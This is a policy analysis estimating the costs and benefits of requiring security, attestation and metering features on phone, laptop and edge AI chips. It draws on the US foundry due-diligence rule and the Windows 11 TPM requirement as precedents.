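| China | Alibaba, Allwinner, Amlogic, Axera, Baidu, Biren, Black Sesame, Cambricon, Enflame, Horizon Robotics, Huawei, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX, Moore Threads, NIO, Rockchip, Sophgo, Unisoc, Xiaomi, XPeng | 21 |
| United States | Amazon, Ambarella, AMD, Apple, Blaize, Cerebras, d-Matrix, Google, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm, SiMa.ai, Synaptics, Syntiant, Tenstorrent, Tesla, Texas Instruments | 20 |
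| Taiwan | Himax, MediaTek, Neuchips, Novatek, Nuvoton, Realtek | 6 |
| South Korea | DeepX, FuriosaAI, Mobilint, Rebellions, Samsung, Telechips | 6 |
| Japan | EdgeCortix, Preferred Networks, Renesas, Sony | 4 |
| Israel | Hailo, Mobileye | 2 |
| Netherlands | Axelera, NXP | 2 |
| Germany, Norway, Switzerland and the UK | Infineon, Nordic Semiconductor, STMicroelectronics, Graphcore | 4, one in each |
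| Total | | 65 |

China and the United States are each home to nearly a third of the listed vendors. China's share of all vendors is probably higher, because many small Chinese firms that make camera and appliance chips are little known abroad. A US mandate on domestic sales would cover these firms' products only when they are imported into the United States.

Sorting the 65 companies by their fastest chip gives a rough count for each cutoff, with some guesswork where companies don't publish full specifications.

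| Cutoff | Designers with at least one covered chip | Typical newcomers at this level |
|---|---|---|
| TPP 4,800 | 20–25 | Nvidia, Google, Huawei, Cerebras |
| TPP 1,600 | 30–35 | Axelera, FuriosaAI, Horizon Robotics |
| TPP 300 | 40–45 | Apple, Samsung, MediaTek, SiMa.ai |
| Any neural processor | 65 named; 100–200 in all (assumed) | Hailo, Rockchip, Himax, Synaptics |

Start-ups are common even at the top of this table. Cerebras and d-Matrix are tiny compared with Nvidia, but their systems sell at prices high enough to absorb certification costs. Companies that sell cheap chips in modest numbers have the most to lose from a mandate. Hailo and DeepX, whose best-known accelerators have a TPP of about 200, are typical of the first such companies covered when the cutoff drops below 300. Lowering it to around 50 adds makers of camera and appliance chips. If the true total is 150, that last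 step adds more than 100 companies, and sellers of cheap, modest-volume chips become the majority.

The vendors that would enter mainly at the lowest cutoff include large companies: Texas Instruments, NXP, STMicroelectronics, Infineon, Renesas and Sony. All of them have large security teams or long experience with secure chips. The lowest cutoff is expensive because it would also add many smaller vendors.

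Lowering the cutoff from 1,600 to 300 adds about 500 million chips but only about ten designers, and most of the added chips are in phones and computers that already have a root of trust. Extending it to any neural processor adds another 1.2 billion chips and more than 100 designers, many of which would have to develop the secure hardware from scratch.

### Who counts as the vendor

Estimates of the number of AI chip companies differ partly because they count different businesses. Eight companies design nearly all the main chips in phones: Apple, Google, Huawei, MediaTek, Qualcomm, Samsung, Unisoc and Xiaomi. Three foundries, TSMC, Samsung and SMIC, make nearly all of these chips, and more than a hundred brands (an assumed figure) put them into phones.

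Licensed designs also make edge vendors harder to count. Himax, Infineon and Nuvoton all sell chips with Arm's Ethos neural processors, so they count as three chip vendors but would count as one company if we counted by who designed the neural processor. Arm isn't among the 65 names because it licenses these designs without selling the finished chips. Counting by parent company would lower the total a little, since Intel controls Mobileye and SoftBank owns Graphcore.

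A cost estimate should usually count chip vendors, since they pay for the silicon, the boot firmware and the certificate. It should list brands' costs for updates and any secure elements separately. Foundries are a poor unit to count because they don't control the firmware that runs on finished chips, even though counting them would make the mandate look easy to administer.

Companies below the cutoff must also do some work to establish that they are below it. One commenter on the original chip controls said that they affected tens of millions of components, other goods, software and technologies, and that each needed marking, analysis or other handling (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The bureau rejected a related complaint that only a small group of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090. A published table of chips and their official TPP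 would spare small device makers most of this work.

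## What happened when two earlier requirements were drawn broadly

Two earlier rules covered far more products than those that had caused concern. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to treat nearly every modern logic chip as a controlled data-centre chip until someone showed otherwise. In 2021 Microsoft made a TPM 2.0 a condition of running Windows 11. Neither rule added much to the cost of making a chip. The Commerce Department's rule was hardest on small chip designers, while Microsoft's was hardest on people who already owned a PC.

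### Why the foundry rule ignores declared performance

A foundry makes a chip from its customer's design and usually has to take the customer's word for how fast the chip will be. Huawei took advantage of this. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter in which Representative John Moolenaar writes that Huawei obtained millions of controlled AI dies from TSMC by ordering through another Chinese company, Sophgo.

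The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded with the foundry due diligence rule. In it, the bureau explains that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into a much faster product. The bureau's previous warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that data-centre chips use. But chips with fewer transistors turned out to be able to exceed the export thresholds.

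Officials therefore chose two properties that can be checked without relying on the designer's honesty. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can establish the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. Both are poor measures of AI performance, because a phone processor and an AI accelerator can use the same process and have similar transistor counts.

The rule covers any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company exports one, it must presume that the chip belongs in class 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption removes the looser treatment that consumer chips otherwise get. Nearly all recent phone and laptop processors fall under the rule. It also covers Rockchip's 8 nm RK3588, which has a TPP of 48, but not the 40 nm ESP32-S3.

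### Three ways to overcome the presumption

1. **The designer is approved or authorised.** The US government has vetted approved designers and published their names. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which it reports to the bureau every quarter.
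2. **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **An approved packaging company does the work.** That company makes the same attestation about the transistor count.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The bureau's explanation gives no figure for 2028. An exporter that can't use any of the three routes must follow all the rules for a 3A090.a chip, including any licence requirement for the destination.

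The rule determines the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The table uses assumed densities and an approximate area for the M1 Max.

| Chip | Area | Transistors per mm² (assumed) | Estimated count | Under 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro, phone | 98.6 mm² | 220 million | 21.7 billion | Yes |
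| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, phone | 126.2 mm² | 220 million | 27.8 billion | Yes |
| Apple M1 Max, large laptop chip | 432 mm² | 170 million | 73 billion | No |

Apple counts 57 billion transistors in the M1 Max, so the chip would exceed even the 2029 limit, whichever method is used. Yet its neural and graphics processors have a combined TPP of about 525, roughly a ninth of the main export threshold. The M1 Max avoids the presumption only because Apple is an approved designer.

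Phone chips pass, but not by much. Assuming 15% more transistors per square millimetre, a 2 nm chip the size of the Snapdragon would have about 32 billion transistors, so it would fail in 2026 and pass in 2027.

### Who got onto the lists

The original lists had 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. The packaging list still had the same 24 names in June 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025).

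Of the 65 AI chip designers counted in the previous section, 18 are on the original approved list, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Nvidia and Texas Instruments. The 21 Chinese companies aren't eligible. The other 26 include some large firms, such as Samsung and Renesas, but most are smaller, like Ambarella, Axelera, DeepX, Hailo, SiMa.ai and Syntiant. Most of the 26 could qualify as authorised designers because of where they are based. Hailo could not, because Israel is in neither group of allied countries. It would need to get approval or use one of the packaging routes.

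The bureau expected the rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That comes to about 570 hours of paperwork a year. At $125 an hour, the equivalent of the $250,000 engineer-year used earlier, this would cost the whole industry about $71,000 a year.

This estimate is surely far below the rule's full cost. It works out to less than 14 minutes for each of the 1,704 submissions, and it leaves out legal advice, changes to contracts and sales lost while a customer waits for a licence. For each authorised designer, the foundry must also complete a form with questions such as whether the company's phone number has the wrong country code and whether public records contradict its account of its business. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain counts as a warning sign, which it must investigate further.

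The bureau also did not estimate the effect on small companies. The law requires that analysis only for rules that must go through advance public notice and comment, and export controls are exempt from that process. A mandate on phones and laptops sold domestically would probably not be exempt.

### The exemptions that industry requested

In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for several changes. The three largest were exemptions:

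| Requested exemption | The association's reason | Fallback it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with fewer than ten billion transistors | They are far below the limit and unlikely to train AI models | Exempt only those without HBM or an equivalent capability |
| Shared prototype wafers, which carry several customers' designs | Each design yields only a few hundred dies, too few to support AI work | A cap of 600 dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user |
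| Test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process | They return to the foundry and never reach a customer | None |

The ten-billion-transistor exemption would have helped edge vendors most. At an assumed 29 million transistors per square millimetre, a 16 nm chip would have to be about 345 mm² to reach the limit, and cheap edge chips are far smaller. At 3 nm, a chip reaches the limit at only 45 mm², so flagship phone chips would still have been subject to the presumption.

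The request for prototype wafers matters especially to small designers, because many of them share a wafer to afford a first version of a chip. Under the rule, a start-up that wants a few hundred samples may face the same checks as a company ordering a million chips.

The association also pointed out that a foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafer, when no finished package exists, so the packaging company can attest only to a plan. It also asked for the transistor count to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the factory produce an even surface. The rule estimates the count from the die's area, so it counts space filled with dummy transistors like any other space.

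None of the three exemptions appears to have been adopted. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the next major revision, in November 2026, instead leaves designers in countries that face a licence requirement with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Companies can comment on the revision until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so the association can ask for the exemptions again.

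The revision closes both packaging routes to designers that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These include some of the designers that need the routes most. Small and mid-sized designers without approved status had been the main users, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean trade newspaper. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia to order AI chips in pieces that each fall below the limit.

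The change can affect ordinary phone chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nm phone processor, has 19 billion transistors by the company's count, well under 30 billion. But Xiaomi is Chinese, so it can't become an approved or authorised designer. According to 이's account of the change, a foundry outside China would apparently need a licence to send Xiaomi the chip, however low its AI performance.

### Changes after April 2026, and enforcement

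Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would keep it only by applying for approved status, and for no more than 180 days after applying. The bureau has since moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026, so the change will affect most authorised designers at the end of the year. If the 180-day limit still applies, a company that applies on the last day will be covered until late June 2027. It will then need approval, a packaging route or, for some destinations, a licence.

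Enforcement has been uncertain for most of the rule's life. The presumption determines how a foundry must classify a chip, but a separate rule determines whether that class of chip needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025. In May 2025 the bureau issued guidance that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the May announcement covered the foundry rule itself, but the bureau's account agrees with Wiley's.

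Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this left the foundry rule without the requirement it depended on. In her letter to the bureau, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she warned that foundries might again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two other senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules on foundries in June, and Moolenaar complained in August that the announcement had "created ambiguity" about what foundries could ship.

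The November revision partly resolves this. It formally ends the worldwide requirement but requires licences for countries of concern and for the five added countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The foundry rule is therefore in force and affects those destinations, but it is still hard to judge from outside how strictly officials apply it.

### Windows 11 and the TPM

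Microsoft had required PC makers to include a TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 machines since July 2016, so the part was already common when the company announced Windows 11's requirements in June 2021. Unlike the earlier rule, the Windows 11 requirement also applied to PCs that people had already bought.

Estimates of how many PCs Windows 11's requirements shut out vary by a factor of two. The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that the end of Windows 10 support could turn 240 million PCs, about a fifth of those in use, into electronic waste because they couldn't run Windows 11. In November 2025 Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, put the number of PCs unable to run it at about 500 million. The higher figure could be right even though Dell sells replacements, because it includes PCs that their owners will keep using.

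Windows 11's processor requirement excluded more machines than its TPM requirement, though the TPM got much of the blame. Windows 11 officially supports Intel processors from roughly the eighth generation (2017) and AMD's from the Ryzen 2000 series (2018). When the software company Lansweeper audited business computers in 2022, about 57% had a supported processor and 65% had a working TPM 2.0. Dropping the TPM requirement would have left at least 43% of these computers ineligible.

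The TPM requirement alone probably excluded very few PCs permanently. Nearly all the supported processors can provide a TPM 2.0 through firmware, so a PC that failed only this requirement usually needed a settings change. AMD's first Ryzen processors could also provide a TPM 2.0 but were not on the supported list.

Many owners didn't know this and rushed to buy separate modules. Shen Ye, an executive at the electronics company HTC, posted soon after the announcement that the price of a module had risen from $24.90 to $99.90. The higher price is at least 33 times the $1.50–3.00 assumed earlier for the TPM chip itself. The modules weren't interchangeable, because motherboard makers used different connectors.

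PC makers mostly avoided adding a separate chip by using the processor's firmware TPM, and motherboard makers issued updates that switched it on by default. Assuming 250 million PCs are sold a year, using firmware instead of a $1.50–3.00 chip in each saves $375–750 million a year.

The firmware version had some drawbacks. In 2022 AMD confirmed that its firmware TPM could make some PCs pause briefly while it accessed a memory chip on the motherboard. AMD offered a firmware update to fix the problem and suggested using a separate TPM as a workaround. A year later, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets from AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's voltage. They needed two to three hours of physical access to the machine, which its owner would have.

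Microsoft also allowed exceptions. PC makers can ship some special-purpose and custom systems without an active TPM if Microsoft approves, and it published a registry setting that let owners upgrade PCs with an unsupported processor or the older TPM 1.2. It supported Windows 10 for free until October 2025, then offered consumers another year of security updates for $30.

### Applying the two cases to a chip mandate

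The safest approach is to exempt devices already sold. Replacing 240 million PCs at an assumed $500 each would cost $120 billion. Most would have needed replacing eventually, but if Windows 11 shortened a six-year life by two years (both figures assumed), a third of the cost, or $40 billion, would be due to its requirements as a whole. The foundry rule avoided this problem by applying only to new shipments, with a grace period for goods already in transit. A mandate that did the same would take time to have much effect. Assuming devices last five years, about 40% of those in use would still lack the features after three years.

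A regulator should also settle exemptions for small chips before the rule starts. The Semiconductor Industry Association made its requests two months after the foundry rule took effect, and they have had no visible result in 20 months. If the exemption were based on process and die area, a foundry could easily check whether a chip qualified, and a small vendor would not have to prove that each new chip is harmless. The area limit would have to apply to the combined area of all the dies in a package, or designers could split a large chip into exempt pieces.

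Approved lists help large companies first because those companies have a compliance record to show. A governance mandate would have the same bias, since the companies most likely to win quick approval already have a root of trust. Approving a security block that any vendor could use would help smaller vendors more than a list of trusted companies would.

The Windows case supports a mandate that specifies a function and lets makers choose how to provide it. That would keep costs down for secure boot and attestation. It would help much less with metering, which neither earlier rule required and which existing chips lack. PC makers had five years between Microsoft's requirement for new machines and Windows 11, while a metering mandate would have to allow time to develop new chips.

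Microsoft could also tolerate a published way around its requirement, because a PC that runs Windows 11 without a proper TPM mainly puts its owner at risk. A regulator could not do the same with a meter, because a published workaround would defeat the meter's purpose.

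## Adding up the cost for four example chips

Based on the figures in the earlier sections, governance features would add $0.04–0.22 to the cost of each flagship phone chip if the design sells 100 million units, and $0.29–1.33 to each laptop processor if it sells ten million. They would add about $8–18 to each cheap edge chip if the design sells a million, and $168–343 to each of a start-up's accelerators if it sells 50,000. Most of the difference comes from fixed costs, which are millions of dollars per design regardless of how many chips the vendor sells.

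### The formula

cost per chip = added silicon + keys and royalties + (engineering + certification) ÷ lifetime sales + (yearly support × years) ÷ lifetime sales

- Added silicon is the extra area multiplied by its price per square millimetre. It includes only features that the chip lacks.
- Keys and royalties are the cost of loading an identity into each chip, plus any fee per chip to a company that licenses the security block.
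- Engineering is the one-off cost of integrating the root of trust, writing its boot firmware, designing the meter and setting up signing keys.
- Certification is what the vendor pays laboratories and governments to test the design.
- Lifetime sales are all the chips of one design that the vendor ever sells.
- Yearly support pays for guarding keys, running the attestation service and issuing updates.

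The formula divides the cost of support by the number of units sold because a team that writes updates costs about the same whether a million or 100 million devices install them.

Sales volume greatly affects the two terms that are divided by it. An assumed one-off cost of $5 million comes to 5 cents for each phone chip, 50 cents for each laptop processor, $5 for each edge chip and $100 for each of the start-up's accelerators.

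### Inputs and results

The phone and laptop chips already have a root of trust, so their vendors pay only for a meter and its upkeep. The other two chips have no root of trust, so their vendors must pay for that as well.

| | Flagship phone chip | Laptop processor | Cheap edge chip | Start-up's accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sales (assumed) | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million | 50,000 |
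| Added silicon, per chip | $0.01–0.05 | $0.01–0.05 | $0.04–0.12 | $0.13–0.26 |
| Keys and royalties, per chip | $0–0.05 | $0–0.05 | $0.05–0.55 | $0.05–0.55 |
| Engineering | $1–5 million | $1–5 million | $2.2–4.5 million | $2.2–4.5 million |
| Certification | $0.08–0.31 million | $0.08–0.31 million | $0.08–0.31 million | $0.08–0.31 million |
| Support for seven years | $1.8–7 million | $1.8–7 million | $6.1–12.3 million | $6.1–12.3 million |

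Several of these inputs are new assumptions. A meter that covers the whole of a phone or laptop chip takes 4–20 engineer-years, and maintaining it takes one to four extra staff. A simpler meter for a small chip takes 2–4 engineer-years, on top of the $1.7–3.5 million for the root of trust. The edge chip uses a 22 nm process and the accelerator a 5 nm one. In the high case for phones and laptops, a regulator wants its own key in every chip, which adds 5 cents per chip.

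| Cost per chip | Flagship phone chip | Laptop processor | Cheap edge chip | Start-up's accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, keys and royalties | $0.01–0.10 | $0.01–0.10 | $0.09–0.67 | $0.18–0.81 |
| Engineering and certification | $0.01–0.05 | $0.11–0.53 | $2.28–4.81 | $46–96 |
| Support | $0.02–0.07 | $0.18–0.70 | $6.10–12.30 | $122–246 |
| Total | $0.04–0.22 | $0.29–1.33 | $8.47–17.78 | $168–343 |

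The start-up would spend at least $8.4 million in total. At an assumed price of $110 each, its 50,000 accelerators would bring in only $5.5 million, so it could not comply alone at any realistic price.

The totals for the two small vendors are probably too high for companies that sell in Europe, because the Cyber Resilience Act could already require a vendor to spend $4–8 million of the programme's cost. Without that amount, the edge chip's added cost is about $4.50–9.80, which is still a lot for a cheap part. Both examples also charge the whole programme to one design, whereas a vendor with several designs would divide the cost among them.

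### Which input changes the answer most

The next table shows how much each total changes when one input moves from its low value to its high value. The last row shows the effect of selling half as many chips as planned, with every other input at its midpoint.

| Change | Flagship phone chip | Laptop processor | Cheap edge chip | Start-up's accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, low to high | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0.13 |
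| Keys and royalties, low to high | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Engineering and certification, low to high | $0.04 | $0.42 | $2.53 | $51 |
| Support, low to high | $0.05 | $0.53 | $6.20 | $124 |
| Half the planned sales | $0.08 | $0.76 | $12.74 | $255 |

For all four chips, poor sales have a worse effect than any other change in the table. Among the costs, support matters most for the laptop, edge and start-up examples. An estimator with limited time should therefore find out how many people a vendor would need for updates before refining the estimate of the security block's area.

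For the phone chip, it matters more whether a regulator would insist on separating the root of trust from the main processor, which it shares on many Android phones. The table leaves this out. The extra silicon would cost 40–54 cents, about twice the high-case total. The same requirement would add a similar amount to the cost of the laptop processor, less than halving its sales would.

Sales can fall short even for the largest vendors. In the first half of 2026, phone-chip shipments fell 15% from a year earlier, and those of MediaTek and Qualcomm fell by more than 25%, according to preliminary Counterpoint Research figures cited in ChannelNews' *Smartphone chip shipments slump as memory prices surge*. A 25% shortfall raises fixed costs per chip by a third, which adds at most 4 cents to the phone chip but $56–114 to the start-up's chip.

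### Prices and margins of low-end chips

Makers of cheap AI chips rarely publish prices, but a listed company's accounts give a good approximation. Axera, a Chinese designer of chips for cameras and cars, shipped 86 million systems-on-chip in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Its revenue was 561.7 million yuan, or 6.5 yuan per chip, which is 91 cents at an assumed 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

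Revenue per chip varies widely around the average. Axera earned 48.2 million yuan from 630,000 vehicle chips, or about $10.60 each. Gasgoo's *Axera Semiconductor Officially Lists on HKEX* says that shipments of its 8850 series, which runs larger AI models on local devices, passed 100,000 in 2024. Axera's revenue from edge AI products that year was 18.6 million yuan, so those chips brought in at most about $26 each. All of these figures may include some income from boards or software.

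Axera's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the chips themselves, was 21.6%, or about 20 cents per chip. This falls far short of covering research, sales and administration, because Axera spent more on research and development alone (596.4 million yuan) than it received in revenue. MediaTek, which designs phone chips, had a gross margin of 46.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *MediaTek’s Q3’26 financial results*).

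The table compares the added costs with these margins. For the edge chip, it uses the price of Axera's vehicle chips, because their yearly sales are closest to a million.

| Example | Price | Gross profit per chip | Added cost as a share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone chip | $150 (assumed) | $69, at MediaTek's margin | 0.1–0.3% |
| Laptop processor | $300 (assumed) | $139, at MediaTek's margin | 0.2–1% |
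| Cheap edge chip | $10.60 | $2.29, at Axera's margin | 370–780% |
| Start-up's accelerator | $110 (assumed) | $55, at an assumed 50% margin | 310–620% |

Axera describes its vehicle chips as high-margin, so the gross profit is probably higher than $2.29. But even at an assumed 40% margin, it would be $4.24, half of the lowest estimate of the added cost.

Even with high sales, a vendor could lose much of its profit on chips that cost under a dollar. Suppose Axera's ordinary camera chips had no usable root of trust, and it sold 86 million a year for five years. Fixed costs would be only 3–5 cents per chip, even with ten years of support. But the silicon for the security block would cost 4–12 cents and loading a key another 5. These two costs total 9–17 cents, or roughly half to nearly all of the gross profit, so the block's area does matter for chips this cheap.

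### How little room cheap devices have

Memory prices are already putting severe pressure on cheap devices. In a December forecast, the market researcher IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Android Authority). Data centres are buying so much memory that phone makers face shortages and higher prices.

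Not all of these phones will disappear. IDC expects total phone shipments to fall by about 314 million over the same two years, less than the 353 million drop in phones under $200. Shipments above $200 must therefore rise by roughly 40 million, probably because price increases push some phones above $200. A $170 phone would pass $200 with an increase of only 18%, and IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%. The forecast for phones under $200 is also volatile, since IDC's previous figure for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

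Rising memory prices have added far more to the cost of a phone than a mandate would. ChannelNews reports that phone memory prices rose by more than 300% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If a cheap phone's memory cost $15 before the rise (assumed), it now costs at least $60. Even a separate secure element at 75 cents would add only a sixtieth of that $45 increase. The forecast is therefore poor evidence that a mandate would wipe out cheap phones, but it does suggest that their makers have already used up most of the savings they could find. If a maker earns an assumed 3% on a $150 phone, or $4.50, an extra 75 cents of cost would take a sixth of its profit.

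### Raising prices

Device makers pass on cost increases that affect all of them. In addition to the brands' price rises, IDC expects the average phone to cost 16.5% more in 2027, at $682, and average PC prices to rise by 15.7%. Buyers respond by keeping their old devices. Phone shipments fell 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in *스마트폰 한파 맞은 AP 양강…미디어텍·퀄컴, AI·車로 돌파구* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report. The steepest falls were at Chinese brands that sell to price-sensitive buyers, including 39% at Oppo and 33% at Vivo.

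A mandate would cost a small chip vendor more per chip than a large competitor, and the small vendor would struggle to pass that cost on. To recover its costs, a vendor that sells 50 million edge chips would need to charge about $0.26–1.01 more per chip, while a rival that sells a million similar chips would need to charge $8.47–17.78 more. Customers would switch long before the smaller vendor's price rose that much, so it could raise its price only by about as much as the larger vendor did.

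### Sharing a common block

Sharing one design across several chips is the most effective way to cut the cost. Suppose one vendor has ten edge chips that each sell a million units, and puts the same root of trust and meter in all of them. It pays $8.4–17.1 million for the shared programme, plus an assumed $500,000 to integrate and certify the design in each of the other nine chips. The added cost per chip falls by 84%, from $8.47–17.78 without sharing to $1.38–2.83.

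Competitors can also share a design, as Caliptra's developers do, because none of them gains much from having its own version of a part that customers hardly notice. A start-up that could adopt a finished, certified block with shared support would still spend $500,000 on its own integration, or about $10 per chip. That is 9% of the price of a $110 accelerator, which is high but manageable.

Chipmakers that use Caliptra still have to support their own products, and support is the largest item in the small vendor's budget. A shared block would save most of the money only if the same organisation also wrote the updates and ran the attestation service. Somebody has to run that shared programme, and small vendors might reasonably hesitate to depend on a competitor for updates and attestation.

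### Dropping products

Recent reports strongly suggest that makers drop cheap products when costs rise sharply. *The budget Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Android phones under $100 as disappearing. *Cheap smartphones could soon be a thing of the past* (Cawley, 2026) puts the potential loss at more than 230 million phones a year by the end of the decade. Laptops face a similar problem, and *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that memory costs are pushing affordable PCs out of the market.

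A mandate would probably remove different products from the ones that memory prices are removing. Memory costs hurt cheap devices however well they sell, while fixed costs mainly hurt chips that sell in small numbers. A vendor can recover its fixed costs only if:

lifetime sales > fixed costs ÷ (gross profit per chip − silicon, keys and royalties)

The $10.60 edge chip would have to sell 3.8–10.6 million units to reach that point. The $110 accelerator would have to sell 150,000–320,000, three to six times as many as the start-up expects. Specialised chips for factory inspection, farm machinery or medical devices may never sell that many. If they don't, their buyers would have to accept older parts or pay for a much more powerful chip than they need.

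The vendor might also stop selling the chip only in the country with the mandate. If we assume that just a fifth of the million edge chips go into products sold in the United States, those 200,000 chips earn a gross profit of about $460,000. No vendor would spend $8.4 million to keep that business. A chip could therefore be withdrawn from that country even if its global market is large.

### Designing just under the cutoff

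Nvidia slowed down its RTX 5090 D to fit the export rules, and a start-up under a governance mandate would have an even stronger incentive to do the same. It could get an accelerator with a TPP of 320 under a cutoff of 300 by slowing it 7%, which would save $168–343 per chip. A phone chipmaker would have no reason to do this, because it would save at most 22 cents per chip and have to sell a slower flagship.

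Most cheap edge chips are well below 300 anyway. If the mandate covered every neural processor, a vendor could avoid it only by changing what the chip contains. The vendor might replace the separate neural processor with extra instructions in the main processor, as the ESP32-S3 microcontroller already does, and argue that the chip no longer has a neural processor. This design would use more energy for the same work, so a battery-powered camera would have shorter battery life.

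### Losing sales to suppliers outside the mandate

A US mandate on domestic sales would apply equally to American and foreign chips. In other countries, a vendor that builds one version for all markets would be at a disadvantage against suppliers that never added the features. Adding 10 cents to a 91-cent camera chip raises its price by 11%.

Capable suppliers outside the mandate already exist. Gasgoo cites a market researcher's finding that Axera shipped more mid-range and high-end AI vision chips for devices than any other company in 2024. Axera says its chips are helping Chinese brands expand abroad. It also reported an operating loss of 756 million yuan in 2025, more than its revenue, so its investors seem willing to accept losses while it grows. A Western rival whose costs rose could not count on Axera to raise its prices too.

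This evidence is indirect, since no country has imposed such a mandate and buyers choose chips for many reasons besides price. A vendor could also sell a version without the features abroad. That would save the cost of the silicon and keys on those chips but not the cost of engineering, and it would require either two designs or a setting that switches the features off. For chips that cost more than a few dollars, selling the same version everywhere would usually be simpler.

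### Who gains from high fixed costs

Large vendors gain most, because the same programme is a trivial expense for them. At the exchange rate Blackwood gives, MediaTek spent about $1.3 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, or $14 million a day. The whole seven-year programme for a small edge chip costs $8.4–17.1 million, which is about one day of that spending. It equals five to eleven weeks of Axera's research and development spending, and may be more than a start-up has raised.

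MediaTek is also moving into the markets where small vendors sell. Its division for tablets, PCs, cars and similar products grew 63% in a year, while its phone revenue fell 17%. By Blackwood's estimate, the division brought in roughly $3 billion in the quarter, almost 40 times Axera's revenue for all of 2025. If a mandate forced out several small edge vendors, a company like MediaTek could take over their customers without having lobbied for the mandate.

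Large companies don't seem to be seeking this advantage. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents many of them, opposed the Chip Security Act and asked for small chips to be exempt from the foundry rule. For a company like Nvidia, the risk of losing foreign customers probably outweighs the chance to weaken a few start-ups. Suppliers of ready-made security blocks, secure elements and laboratory tests have less to lose, and they would gain sales from every vendor the mandate covered.

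A government could remove most of the advantage by paying for a shared block. If 100 small vendors each ran their own programme for one chip, together they would spend $840 million to $1.7 billion over seven years. With a shared block, the total would be about $83–116 million, assuming each vendor spent $500,000 on integration and the central support team were five times the size of a single vendor's.

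## Judging what covering low-end chips would gain

The main reason to extend a mandate to phones, laptops and edge chips would be to stop people from pooling them to train a frontier model, one near the limit of current AI capabilities. Such pooling is not a realistic threat with today's hardware. A million phones would do the training work of perhaps 340 Nvidia H100s, and the large training runs that have succeeded over the internet used data-centre, workstation and gaming chips.

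A TPP cutoff of 300 would cover about 320 million phones and 100 million laptops and desktops a year. Based on the earlier per-chip estimates, metering them would cost roughly $42–203 million a year and add very little protection.

### A million 40-TOPS devices

A million devices at 40 TOPS each have a combined speed of 40 million TOPS. An H100 reaches 1,979 dense TOPS at the same 8-bit precision, so on paper the devices equal about 20,200 H100s. That is more than the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

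The 40-TOPS rating describes an NPU running a finished model. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's weights should change. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that an iPhone 17 Pro took about 0.01 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) to adapt a 3-billion-parameter model to one user's data. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, that is 1.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 297 trillion when running at 30% of its peak, the share that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes for large data centres, so it does the work of about 165 phones.

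| Adjustment | H100s that a million phones would equal |
|---|---|
| Advertised speed at 8 bits | 20,200 |
| Realistic training speed for both | 6,100 |
| Phones free for only eight hours a day | 2,000 |
| Loss from training 10,000 copies of the model | 340 |

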